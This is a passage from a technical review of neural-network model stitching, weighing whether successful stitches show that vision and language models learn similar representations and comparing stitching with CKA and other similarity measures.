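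The objection probably applies less to the 2021 experiments, because the networks and the stitching layer all learned from CIFAR-10, leaving the stitching layer less to adapt to. Each plot also includes a rough control. The extra layer should help as much when the bottom and top layers both come from networks trained on 10,000 images as when the bottom layers come from one trained on 25,000. The difference between these two curves is therefore a fairer measure of the gain than the distance from zero. Placing the epoch-80 layers under the epoch-80 network provides the same kind of control.

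The 2021 results also hold up better when the roles are swapped. Wide layers improved narrow networks but narrow layers did not improve wide ones, as one would expect if one representation is better for the task. Smith and colleagues' clearest contradiction involves a network tested on a kind of image it had never seen, at the earliest cut, where even untrained layers stitch well. In the same table, the Correlated network's early layers help Digit and Digit's early layers hurt Correlated, as one would expect if Correlated is the better network. Their result still shows that a gain does not always identify the better representation. To show that one network's layers are better, researchers need to test the swap in both directions and stitch each network to itself.

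### A weak model at the bottom or on top

Mai and colleagues stitched together large vision models and included self-stitches for comparison. One of the models, CLIP, performed poorly on their satellite images. The table gives accuracies for CLIP and two models it was stitched with.

| Stitched model | Cut after layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP self-stitch | 48.5% | 63.1% | 59.6% | 60.7% |
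| DINOv2 self-stitch | 41.5% | 59.7% | 68.2% | 69.9% |
| CLIP under DINOv2 | 53.1% | 65.8% | 63.3% | 64.0% |
| DINOv2 under CLIP | 54.1% | 68.1% | 72.0% | 71.9% |
| SigLIP2 self-stitch | 50.5% | 62.0% | 69.4% | 68.9% |
| CLIP under SigLIP2 | 48.3% | 68.9% | 65.4% | 62.9% |
| SigLIP2 under CLIP | 59.8% | 70.7% | 73.2% | 71.9% |

At the two late cuts, placing CLIP's layers below either partner's reduces accuracy by 4 to 6 points compared with the partner's self-stitch. Placing CLIP's late layers on top does not lower accuracy. SigLIP2 under CLIP reaches 73.2% at layer 18, the paper's best result for any pair on this task. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weak bottom model may discard information that no top model can recover, while a fairly weak top model can still work well with rich features.

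This is the asymmetry that "more is better" predicts, and it remains after applying the control that Smith and colleagues' example shows is needed. Some of the asymmetry is inevitable, however, because a model stitched after layer 22 of 24 consists almost entirely of the bottom model, so a weak bottom model will give a weak result.

The results at earlier cuts fit this explanation less well. At layer 14, stitches with CLIP as the bottom model beat both partners' self-stitches by 6 to 7 points. CLIP also isn't weaker by every measure. Its linear probe is only 0.3 points below DINOv2's, and its self-stitches at layers 6 and 14 are better than DINOv2's. CLIP's disadvantage seems to arise in its later layers, so it would be more accurate to say that its late features are weak for this task than that all its layers are worse.

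The ranking also depends on how the stitching layer is trained. Mai and colleagues trained it only to reproduce the top model's final features, then fitted a linear classifier. With DINOv2's early layers feeding SigLIP2's later ones, accuracy was between 51.0% and 56.1% across six cuts. The reverse arrangement had between 43.3% and 50.8%, so DINOv2 was the better choice for the early layers even though it is the weaker model by linear probe. This is probably because the stitching layer learns to copy the top model's output, so a better top model gives it a better target. Training on the task itself removes that target and allows better early layers to improve accuracy.

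### Do features stay the same as networks grow?

If larger networks learn better versions of the same features, networks should become more alike as they get wider. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained networks of many widths and used each training image only once or a few times, so that memorisation played little part. On CIFAR-5m, the set of synthetic images, ResNets with 128 or more channels had nearly identical loss curves throughout training, gave nearly the same scores to individual test images, and had nearly the same distributions of internal activations.

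Harder tasks required more width, about 512 channels for ImageNet and about 4,000 for a language model trained on Wikipedia text. On these tasks, networks of different widths matched each other early in training, then the narrower ones gradually fell behind, while the widest continued to match each other the longest.

These results fit the idea that a narrow network has a rougher version of what a wide one has. Vyas and colleagues also tested whether this roughness is only noise from the random starting weights. If it were, averaging the outputs of many narrow networks would remove the difference between narrow and wide networks. Averaging removed only a small part of it, and a single wide network still did better than a large group of narrow ones, so narrow networks must also share some systematic shortcoming. It is therefore too simple, at least for width, to say that networks have the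 same fur signal with more or less noise. A wide network may have features that no narrow one has.

The consistency across widths that Vyas and colleagues report depends on how they scaled the starting weights and step sizes with width. They used a scheme called μP, which keeps the amount of feature learning constant as networks grow, and they report that another common scaling doesn't produce the same consistency. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) reports that, under μP, loss curves for different widths agree more closely when feature learning is stronger. Bansal and colleagues trained ordinary ResNets with many passes over the same images, a setting in which Vyas and colleagues found larger differences between widths.

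Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test on language models in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They joined a smaller and a larger model from the same family with an affine stitching layer, then measured the loss in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), where lower is better.

| Smaller and larger model | Smaller, intact | Larger, intact | Larger model's early layers under the smaller | Smaller model's early layers under the larger |
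| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million weights | 3.60 | 3.14 | 4.21 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.35 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion weights | 2.52 | 2.36 | 2.73 | 3.28 |

In all three families, the larger model's early layers made the smaller model worse, by 8% to 17%. To save computation, Chen and colleagues trained the stitching layer by direct matching, which means they trained it to reproduce the smaller model's own activations. A perfect match would only have equalled the smaller model's performance, and the training did not reward exceeding it, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict "more is better". The experiment is a fair test of whether the two models' activations correspond, and they do so fairly well, but training on the task loss might have made some of the stitched models better than the smaller model.

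Chen and colleagues also checked which features the two models share by training a sparse autoencoder on the smaller Pythia model and using the stitching layers to transfer it to the larger one. A sparse autoencoder breaks a layer's activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The transferred autoencoder was clearly worse than one trained on the larger model from scratch, but using it as a starting point for further training cut the computation needed to reach a high quality by 30% to 50%. Many of its features must therefore have been close to ones the larger model uses.

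Directions in activation space that make a model answer in a particular language transferred unevenly between the two Gemma models. For each language, the transferred direction either worked almost as well as the larger model's own or hardly worked at all.

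## Does a successful stitch show that two representations are similar?

Stitching experiments measure a change in error, while the Anna Karenina scenario is a claim about representations. Bansal and colleagues get from one to the other with an argument that has roughly five premises:

1. The stitching penalty is low at every layer.
2. The stitching layer only translates between the networks and does none of the task itself.
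3. The bottom network therefore supplies the information that the top network's late layers normally use.
4. Two representations that supply the same information are similar.
5. The tested pairs are typical of successful networks in general.

Bansal and colleagues sometimes treat the link between stitching and similarity as a fact about networks, writing that two networks with very different internal representations "would fail to be stitching connected". Elsewhere they treat it as a definition, writing that having essentially equivalent representations is "what it means to be stitching-connected". If the link is a definition, it can't be refuted, but "similar" would mean only "can be stitched", and the experiments would not support the idea that good vision networks share curve detectors or any other particular features.

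The low penalty is fairly well supported, but the other premises are more doubtful. For networks that differ only in their random seeds, the main exception to the low penalty is the loss of about 18 points that Csiszárik and colleagues found after the first convolution of a narrow ResNet-20. Networks trained on coarse or random labels are a clearer exception at late layers.

### Can the stitching layer do more than translate?

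The untrained-network control showed that the stitching layer can't solve CIFAR-10 from random features when the cut is late in the network. The layer could still perform a small computation that the stitched network needs to succeed, if the bottom network's features make that computation easy.

Smith and colleagues demonstrated this by stitching a digit-recognition network to itself and training the stitching layer with every label moved up by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. Both sides of the cut came from the same network, so a faithful translation would have left the activations unchanged and produced almost no correct answers under the shifted labels. At the later cuts, the stitched network still matched the intact network's 99% accuracy. Shifting the labels by other amounts gave similar results. The digit network lost some accuracy at early cuts.

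Near the output, the stitching layer can map the activations for one class to the label for another. A successful stitch there doesn't show that the layer matches the two representations correctly, or even that only one way of matching them works.

Athanasiadis and colleagues found a related problem with photographs. They joined the early layers of a network trained on ten ImageNet classes to the late layers of a CIFAR-10 network. They then added a few pixels to each CIFAR-10 picture, in a colour that indicated its class, and trained the stitching layer on these pictures. Neither network had been trained on such pixels, so any use of them had to come from the stitching layer. To measure that use, the researchers swapped the pixel patterns between classes and checked how far the stitched network's predictions moved away from those of the intact CIFAR-10 network. The stitched network relied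 on the pixels under every standard way of training the stitching layer.

The pictures in the 2021 experiments had no such pixels added, but ordinary datasets can contain accidental shortcuts. Smith and colleagues point out that there is no algorithm for deciding when stitching is applicable.

### Correct answers from the wrong information

A stitching layer that does very little could still join networks that rely on different information. In the coloured-digit experiments, the Digit network had learned to use shape and ignore colour, and the Colour network had learned the opposite. Smith and colleagues joined the Colour network's early layers to the Digit network's late layers and used pictures in which shape and colour both indicate the class. At all five cuts, the stitched network was more accurate than the intact Digit network.

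The Colour network may still have passed on some information about shape, even though its task did not require it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues took a bottom network trained on plain coloured squares and a top network trained on greyscale digits. They trained the stitching layer on coloured squares alone, with each colour standing for one digit. The stitched network had 100% accuracy at every cut, compared with 99.0% for the intact digit network on digits.

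They then removed the bottom network as well. For each class, they drew one random list of numbers, with as many entries as the top network takes as input at the cut, and made thousands of copies with a little noise added to each. This gave one tight cluster of points per class, unrelated to any picture. When they fed 1,000 such clusters to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, accuracy was under 5% at the first two cuts, 96.59% at the third and 100% after that.

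The table compares this with two stitches between real networks. In the first, the early layers come from an ImageNet network and the later layers from a network trained to recognise birds from spectrograms of their songs. The stitched network classifies photographs from ten ImageNet classes. In the second, the later layers come from a network trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with altered textures that forces networks to rely more on shape, and the task is ordinary ImageNet. The last column gives the accuracy that Smith and colleagues used for comparison.

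| Bottom and top | Before block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final linear layer | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise clusters under ImageNet network | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet network under birdsong network | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet network under Stylized network | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |

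Smith and colleagues attribute the successful stitches to class clusters. A top network outputs "3" for a whole region of possible activations at the cut. If the bottom network's activations already form one cluster per class, the stitching layer only has to move each cluster into the right region, whether the clusters come from shapes, colours or a random number generator.

They tested this by spreading the noise more widely, which makes the clusters harder to separate. With a digit network cut before its third block, accuracy fell from 99.7% at a cluster radius of 0.5 to 96.0% at 1.0. The intact network's accuracy was 98%, so a researcher could produce a positive, negative or zero penalty just by adjusting the noise.

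This undermines the inference that two representations share information because the stitched network answers correctly. The top network might normally receive edges and textures at the cut and work out the class from them, but in the noise experiment it receives a signal that already identifies the class, in a form that happens to trigger the right answer.

#### How close these experiments come to the 2021 setting

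In the 2021 experiments, the stitching layer generally trained on a task that the top network could already do. The same is true of the Colour-under-Digit stitches and the stitch with the ImageNet network under the Stylized network.

In the experiments with coloured squares, noise clusters, shifted labels and birdsong, Smith and colleagues left the 2021 setting to make sure that the bottom network couldn't be leaking the information the top network had learned to use. The top networks in these experiments can't do the new task by themselves. The birdsong network, for instance, classifies only 6.6% of the photographs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Smith and colleagues therefore compared the stitched networks' accuracy with the top network's accuracy on its original task.

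The colour experiments also fail the control that Bansal and colleagues used, which was to stitch with an untrained network. When Smith and colleagues put an untrained network under the digit network and used coloured squares, accuracy was again 100% at every cut. A linear classifier can identify the colour from any layer of an untrained ResNet-18, so the bottom network needed no training. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, untrained networks had a high penalty at late cuts. Requiring this control would rule out the colour experiments as too easy but allow the 2021 experiments. Smith and colleagues reply that Bansal and colleagues never made the control a condition for using stitching.

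An experiment by Athanasiadis and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures with the revealing pixels added, and it relied on the pixels so heavily that it did only slightly better than chance on ordinary CIFAR-10. They then stitched its early layers to the later layers of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, using pictures with the pixels. The ordinary network classifies these pictures about as well as normal ones, so the experiment stays within the 2021 setting. When the cut was deep, the stitched network's predictions still agreed closely with those of the intact ordinary network, even though one original network relied on the pixels and the other on the animals and vehicles.

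### Late layers in place of early ones

Bansal and colleagues always cut the two networks at the same depth, but Hernandez and colleagues tried every combination of depths for all 256 ordered pairs of their 16 small ResNets. Where the activation maps differed in size, the stitching layer also resized them.

They expected each layer to fit one or two layers at a similar depth in the other network. Instead, a layer of the bottom network could replace any layer of the top network that came at the same relative depth or earlier. If the bottom network has I layers and the top network J, then layer i could replace layer j whenever

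j/J ≤ i/I.

In two networks with eight blocks each, the activations after block 6 of one could replace those after block 2 of the other with an accuracy near 90%, but not the other way round. The same pattern appeared between ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34.

If a low penalty meant similarity, block 6 of one network would be similar to both block 2 and block 6 of the other, which supposedly do quite different work. The cluster account explains the pattern easily, because late activations nearly identify the class and the stitching layer can pass this information to the top network at any earlier point. To stitch early activations into a late block, a linear stitching layer would have to replace all the skipped layers.

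Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. Late layers may still contain everything the top network needs, which may be only the class, or the stitching layer may be "hacking" the top network with unrealistic activations that happen to produce the right answer. To test the second explanation, they compared the stitching layer's output with the top network's own activations. The mismatch was usually larger than it was for a stitching layer trained to copy those activations, but the difference was smaller than they had predicted, and they considered the test inconclusive.

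### Which cuts are informative?

A low stitching penalty at an early cut is weak evidence of shared learning because an untrained bottom network also has a low penalty there. The same is true at a late cut, where the penalty can be low just because the bottom network has clustered the inputs by class. A low penalty at a cut in between is better evidence, provided that untrained networks fail there and that the bottom network has not yet separated the classes.

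The noise experiment doesn't rule out this middle range, even though noise clusters worked from the third block on. Smith and colleagues' blocks are groups of smaller residual blocks, and the cut before the third comes after only 7 of the ResNet-50's 16 residual blocks. Alain and Bengio's linear classifiers still misclassified most ImageNet pictures at about that depth, so a real network's activations don't form such clean clusters there. When two real networks stitch well here, the bottom network must be giving the top network's remaining layers something they can process further.

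Smith and colleagues' own results support this. At the cut before the third block, the birdsong network reached only 25.0% accuracy on ten classes with the ImageNet network's features, where guessing would give 10%. The Stylized network reached 61.5% on 1,000 classes with the same kind of features, slightly above its own 60.2%. At this depth, accuracy depends heavily on what the top network has learned. The birdsong stitch exceeded its comparison value only at the final linear layer, where any stitched network is just a linear classifier on the bottom network's features.

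Hernandez and colleagues also connected trained early layers to *untrained* late layers, and accuracy was low at most cuts. So the late layers of a successful stitch aren't just a random nonlinear decoder.

This evidence has gaps. Smith and colleagues ran each ResNet-50 experiment once, with 20 passes through the data and no tuning of the stitching layer, and Mai and colleagues found that poor training alone can lower accuracy by more than 25 points at an early cut. The informative range may also be narrower on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are easier to separate than ImageNet's thousand. Training a linear classifier on the bottom network's activations at every cut would be a useful check. If the stitched network does much better than both this classifier and a stitch with an untrained bottom network, clusters and random features can't explain its success.

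### Matching activations instead of answers

One response to these problems is direct matching, which trains the stitching layer to minimise the distance between its output and the top network's own activations. If the stitching layer is linear, the minimum can be computed exactly, which removes the randomness of training. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* lists this randomness as a source of instability in stitching.

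Balogh and Jelasity compared the two methods on ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. They tested how well they could match layers using each score. Within one network, the layer most similar to a given layer should be that layer itself. Between two networks that differ only in seed, it should be the layer at the same position. The table gives the share of layers matched correctly with each score, with the rate for random guessing in the last row.

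| Score | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Two seeds, ResNet-18 | Two seeds, transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task-loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

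Under task-loss matching, a transformer layer usually appeared more similar to some other layer of the same network than to itself. Many of the stitched networks had nearly the same accuracy, so a handful of test images could decide which layer came first. Accuracy after task-loss matching therefore hardly distinguishes one layer from another.

Balogh and Jelasity also found better evidence for the hacking explanation. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the activations that the network normally produces there from unusual ones. When the stitching layer was trained on the task loss, the detectors could often separate the stitched activations from normal ones perfectly. This happened even in some self-stitches, where the stitching layer began with the perfect solution of passing its input on unchanged, and training moved it away from that. With direct matching, the activations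 looked normal whenever the stitched network performed well.

The self-stitches produced unusual activations even though they involved only one representation, so unusual activations don't prove that two representations differ. But they show that a stitch trained on task loss can succeed without reproducing the activations the top network normally receives, contrary to what the third premise assumes.

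Direct matching can err in the other direction because it gives the stitching layer no information about which mismatches the later layers will ignore and which they will amplify. Hernandez and colleagues couldn't get high accuracy from stitching layers trained to copy activations, even with 30 passes through the data instead of four. On the transformers, using the accuracy of direct matching to find the corresponding layer in another network was barely better than guessing.

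Direct matching doesn't fully solve the problem of different information either. When the colour of a few pixels and the shape of a cat always occur together, a stitching layer can learn to turn "cat-coloured pixel" into the top network's typical activations for cats. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that direct matching, too, made the pixel-dependent network look similar to the ordinary one at the deepest cuts.

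### Requiring a good stitch in both directions

Almudévar and Ortega, who require a successful stitch in each direction, score a pair of representations by the worse of its two stitches. If A₁ and A₂ are the accuracies of the intact networks, and A₁→₂ is the accuracy with network 1 at the bottom and network 2 on top, the score is

min(A₁→₂ / A₂, A₂→₁ / A₁).

Researchers trained stitching layers for 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 networks. Stitching in the two directions often gave similar results, but for many pairs the results differed greatly, so a stitch in only one direction can be quite misleading.

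Requiring stitching to work in both directions removes the strange pattern that Hernandez and colleagues found. A late layer can replace an early one but not the reverse, so the pair gets a low score. The condition j/J ≤ i/I and its reverse can both hold only if the two layers are at the same relative depth, which is what Hernandez and colleagues had originally expected.

Stitching does not distinguish the Colour network from the Digit network. At the cut before the first residual block, each network did at least as well with the other's early layers as with its own. The score is therefore 1, although one network relies on colour and the other on shape. Both representations contain enough information to identify the class in these pictures, and a score based on accuracy can't show whether that information is colour or shape.

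Almudévar and Ortega also measured how accurately a stitching layer could reconstruct one network's activations from the other's, again in both directions. When reconstruction was nearly perfect, stitching almost always worked. But stitching also worked for many pairs with poor reconstruction. These pairs count against the fourth premise if "similar" refers to everything a representation contains.

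### Testing what each network ignores

Networks that rely on different cues also ignore different changes to their input. A network that uses only colour can't distinguish a red 0 from a plain red square, whereas one that uses shape can. Athanasiadis and colleagues developed invariance-aware stitching to take account of a network's invariances, which are changes to the input that leave its activations the same. Their method has five steps.

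1. Choose a training picture x and compute the bottom network's activations r(x) at the cut.
2. Start from random noise and adjust its pixels over 200 steps to make ‖r(x′) − r(x)‖ / ‖r(x)‖ as small as possible. The resulting picture x′ may look nothing like x, but the bottom network's activations at the cut are almost the same for both.
3. Feed x′ to the intact top network and record its response.
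4. Train the stitching layer to make the stitched network reproduce that response to x′.
5. Test the stitched network on ordinary pictures and compare its predictions with the intact top network's.

Suppose the bottom network uses only colour and the top network only shape, and x is a red 0. The picture x′ will contain the same red but probably no 0. In ordinary stitching, the target is the top network's answer to x, which is "0", so the stitching layer learns to turn red into "0". In the new method, the target is the top network's answer to x′, which could be anything. Other red training pictures lead to other answers, so the stitching layer can't learn a consistent rule, and the stitched network does badly on ordinary pictures. If both networks use shape, x′ should contain whatever parts of the 0 they both respond to, and the top network should still answer "0".

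The last step compares class probabilities picture by picture. If p and q are the two networks' lists of probabilities, their agreement is

p·q / max(p·p, q·q),

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Identical lists give 100%. If one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the agreement is 0.58/0.82, or about 71%, although both choose the same class. This is a stricter test than the stitching penalty.

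#### What the stricter test finds

Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four kinds of ResNet-18 under the same CIFAR-10 network: the network itself, a network trained from a different seed, a SimCLR network with a trained classifier, and the network that depended on coloured pixels. With ordinary stitching, all four had high agreement at deep cuts. With the new method, agreement fell more steeply for each successive kind, and for the pixel-dependent network it soon dropped to chance.

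Repeating the method with the true label of x as the target, instead of the top network's response to x′, gave results that resembled those of ordinary stitching. The bottom network's representations of the artificial pictures therefore still carried the class, and agreement dropped because the top network responded to the pictures differently.

The method also largely stopped the stitching layer from exploiting pixels that neither network had learned to use. The results were broadly the same with another convolutional architecture, two sizes of vision transformer and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. But when the larger transformer was stitched to itself, one version of the method failed to find the obvious solution of leaving the activations unchanged.

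The four networks rank in the order one would expect if the method measures shared features. The size of the drop in agreement is harder to interpret. The artificial pictures start as random noise, and two networks could use the same features in photographs but react differently to inputs unlike their training data. The lower agreement between networks with different seeds might reflect those different reactions. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of similarity to check their scores against.

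The evidence for the Anna Karenina scenario is mixed. Networks trained with different seeds are more alike than networks that rely on different cues, so class clusters alone don't explain their success at ordinary stitching. But they don't ignore the same things, and the difference is greater between supervised and self-supervised networks, which Bansal and colleagues had described as having similar features.

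### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

The fifth premise is that the results for the tested pairs hold for successful networks in general. One way to test this is with adversarially trained networks, which the 2021 experiments did not include.

An adversarial example is a picture with a small change, often invisible to people, calculated to make a network give the wrong answer. In adversarial training, the network learns from such examples, which makes it more robust but usually less accurate on normal pictures. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a network still classifies correctly under attack, and it is close to zero for an ordinary network.

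Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, stitched robust ResNet-18s to ordinary ones on CIFAR-10. When the stitching layer was trained on normal images, accuracy on such images was between the two intact networks' accuracies at every cut, whichever network came first. The networks were therefore compatible by the 2021 standard.

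The results for robust accuracy were different. With an ordinary network at the bottom, the stitched network lost all its robustness once the cut was beyond the first few layers. With a robust network at the bottom, it stayed robust only at the last cuts. Even stitching two robust networks together lost much of the robustness when the cut was in the first half, and so did stitching a robust network to itself. The self-stitching result means the stitching layer caused some of the loss, so the loss alone doesn't show that the representations differ.

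Balogh and Jelasity therefore also trained the stitching layer on adversarial examples. Two robust networks could then be joined at any layer with both kinds of accuracy preserved. A robust network and an ordinary one generally could not, except near the output when the robust network was at the bottom and, to a lesser extent, very close to the input. They suggest that late layers are easy to join because both networks have already grouped the pictures by class, and that early and late cuts test different kinds of compatibility. Smith and colleagues gave a similar explanation, based on clusters, two years later.

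Athanasiadis and colleagues repeated the comparison with invariance-aware stitching. Robust and ordinary networks now looked clearly different on normal pictures too, where they had seemed compatible under ordinary stitching. Pairs of robust networks were more similar than any other combination, including pairs of ordinary networks. If that is right, robust networks, which are trained with an additional constraint, come closest to the Anna Karenina scenario, and the ordinary networks of the 2021 experiments differ more from one another.

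Other tests only partly support the idea that robust networks converge. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) compared many architectures at several levels of robustness, using the activations just before the final classification layer. On ImageNet, more robust networks had more similar representations according to four different measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, three of the four measures showed no significant trend for normal pictures. The networks' predictions for normal pictures agreed less as robustness increased, and differences in accuracy could not fully explain the drop.

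Klabunde and colleagues also used artificial pictures, which they made by altering a photograph until one network's activations matched those for a different photograph. For these pictures, more robust networks did have more similar activations and predictions on every dataset tested. This fits the results of invariance-aware stitching, which uses similar artificial pictures. Adversarial training seems to make networks more alike in which changes to a picture they ignore, but doesn't reliably make their representations of normal pictures more alike.

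## What direct measures of similarity say about convergence

Stitching compares two networks by the answers they produce when joined. Researchers can also compare the networks' activations directly, without choosing a task or training anything. If all successful networks learn roughly the same representations, direct measures should also give high scores. They sometimes do, but in several of the 2021 experiments, CKA, the best-known direct measure, gave low scores to networks that stitched well.

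### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA as a way to compare networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). To compute the linear version, a researcher runs the same pictures through both networks and finds the covariance between each unit of one layer and each unit of the other. The covariance is positive if two units tend to be above their averages for the same pictures, and zero if they have no linear relationship. Bansal and colleagues give the formula as

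CKA(r, r′) = ‖Cov(r, r′)‖² / (‖Cov(r)‖ · ‖Cov(r′)‖).

Here r and r′ are the two representations, Cov(r, r′) is the table of covariances between their units, and Cov(r) is the table of covariances among the units of r. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Rotating a representation or scaling all of it by one number leaves the score unchanged, but other invertible linear transformations can change it, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) points out.

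The earlier example of appending 1,000 random numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose r has 64 uncorrelated features with variance 1, and r′ has the same 64 features plus 1,000 features of independent noise, also with variance 1. The table of covariances between r and r′ contains 64 ones and otherwise zeros, so the numerator is 64. The denominator is √64 × √1064, which gives

CKA = 64 / (8 × 32.6) = √(64/1064) ≈ 0.25.

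The cost to a stitching layer is still zero.

The same arithmetic covers other cases. The table starts from the 64 features and assumes that the later layers ignore any extra ones.

| Difference between the representations | CKA | Cost to a linear stitch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 noise features with variance 1 in one of them | 0.25 | None |
| 1,000 noise features with variance 0.01 in one of them | 0.999 | None |
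| One feature ten times as large in one of them | 0.20 | None |
| One extra, unrelated feature in each, with variance 100 | 0.006 | None |
| One of the 64 features missing from the bottom network | 0.99 | Severe if the task depends on it |

CKA gives the most weight to whatever varies most in a network's activations, whether or not the network uses it. A low score therefore doesn't establish that two networks are incompatible, and the last row shows that a high score doesn't establish that they are compatible.

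CKA is more reliable for finding corresponding layers. Csiszárik and colleagues note that, in Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, CKA could identify the matching layers of networks trained from different seeds, while several older scores based on correlations could not. Balogh and Jelasity later found the same strength when they compared CKA with stitching. But the matching layer only has to score higher than the others, so its CKA could still be only 0.4.

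### Where CKA and stitching disagreed in 2021

Bansal and colleagues compared CKA with stitching for most of their main experiments.

| Pair of networks | CKA | Stitching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different random seeds | Varies, can be 0 | Up to 3 points more error |
| SimCLR and supervised, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 to 0.9 | Up to 3 points more error |
| 5,000 and 25,000 training images | As low as 0 | Better layers help the weaker network |
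| 0.25 and 2 times the standard width | 0.7 to 0.9 | Wide layers help the narrow network |
| Epochs 80 and 160 | Similar | Later layers help the earlier network |

The zero for different seeds needs some context. In the paper's own CIFAR-10 comparison, two supervised networks with different seeds were more alike under CKA than the SimCLR and supervised pair. For cases where networks with different seeds look very different, Bansal and colleagues cite Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, who found that some stretches of layers differ between initialisations.

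A CKA of exactly 0 would be hard to reconcile with a faithful stitch, because it would mean that no unit in one layer has any linear relationship with any unit in the other. A linear stitching layer could then pass on nothing about the top network's usual activations, so the stitch could succeed only by feeding that network unfamiliar ones. The fourth row of the earlier table suggests a less drastic explanation for a CKA near 0. Two networks can share dozens of features exactly and still score near 0 if each also has one large feature of its own. A researcher could tell these cases apart by checking how well a linear map predicts one layer's activations from the other's.

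Bansal and colleagues conclude that CKA exaggerates the differences between representations by counting ones that don't matter for classification. They also point out that CKA is symmetric, so when one network has the better representation, CKA can only show that the two are far apart, not which is better.

But stitching may miss differences that matter. Athanasiadis and colleagues' invariance-aware stitching, which doesn't use covariances, later gave the same result as CKA, with a SimCLR and a supervised network less alike than two supervised ones. Both methods are unlikely to be wrong in the same way, so the difference between self-supervised and supervised networks is probably real, even if a ten-class task doesn't reveal it. There is no such check for the networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images, and their low CKA could come from a few large, useless features.

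### A bound on the stitching error

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* connects the two kinds of measurement with a theorem. After some rearrangement, it is

√R_stitched ≤ √R_top + κ√M.

R_top is the top network's mean squared error, and R_stitched is the lowest error that stitching can reach. M, the misalignment, is the mean squared error of the best linear map from the bottom network's activations at the cut to the top network's activations there. κ limits how much the top network's layers after the cut can magnify a change in their input.

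The proof uses that best linear map as the stitching layer. Its output differs from the top network's usual activations by a root mean square of √M, which the remaining layers can turn into a difference of at most κ√M in the final output. Adding this to the top network's own error gives the bound.

If R_top is 0.04, M is 0.01 and κ is 1, the right-hand side is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the stitched network's error is at most 0.09. But κ can be much larger in a deep network. If it were 22, as in the earlier example of a mismatch growing through 22 layers, the bound on the error would be almost 6. A classifier that gave every class a score of zero would have an error of only 1 (when the correct class should get 1 and the rest 0), so the bound would not guarantee that the stitched network does better than that classifier.

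The theorem assumes squared error and a stitching family that includes all linear maps. It also uses M rather than CKA, and the two can differ greatly. In the example with 1,000 noise features, M is 0 when the noisy network is at the bottom, because a linear map can discard the noise, yet CKA is 0.25. When one feature is missing, CKA is 0.99 but M is 1, which is the whole variance of that feature. So the theorem is consistent with the low CKA values of 2021, and a high CKA alone doesn't guarantee a good stitch.

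A small M guarantees a good stitch if κ is moderate, but networks can also stitch well when M is large, because the linear map's errors may not affect the later layers' output. A second theorem in the paper bounds the gap between two networks' errors when their layers are well aligned at a similar distance from the output. It shows that similar representations lead to similar success, which is the converse of the Anna Karenina claim.

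### Matching units and groups of units

Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared separately trained networks unit by unit in *Convergent Learning* (2015), before CKA existed. They trained four networks with the same eight-layer architecture on ImageNet from different seeds. The networks' accuracies were between 58.65% and 58.84%. They then recorded every unit's activations over the whole validation set and paired each unit in one network with the most strongly correlated unit in another.

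In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1. The worst had correlations of about 0.3, so one unit accounts for only 9% of the other's variance. Every convolutional layer had some units with nearly perfect counterparts and others with none. On average, the match was best in the first layer and worst in the fourth. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, made little difference.

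Many units matched much less well when each could have only one partner. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent human faces while another uses five, leaving the sixth without a partner. They conclude that networks share a core of features but not the rarer ones. They also conclude that small groups of units often cover the same subspace (the set of all weighted sums of their activations) even though the individual units don't match.

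A linear stitching layer can translate between two such groups, but it can't supply a rare feature that the bottom network never learned. The low stitching penalties therefore suggest that the rare features contribute little to accuracy, or that other features can replace them.

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) compares groups of units more systematically. It describes each unit by its list of activations over a set of inputs. A group in one network matches a group in another if weighted sums of either group's lists can reproduce every list in the other, within a small relative error ε. This resembles the reasoning behind linear stitching, because the next layer computes weighted sums and can get the same input from either group.

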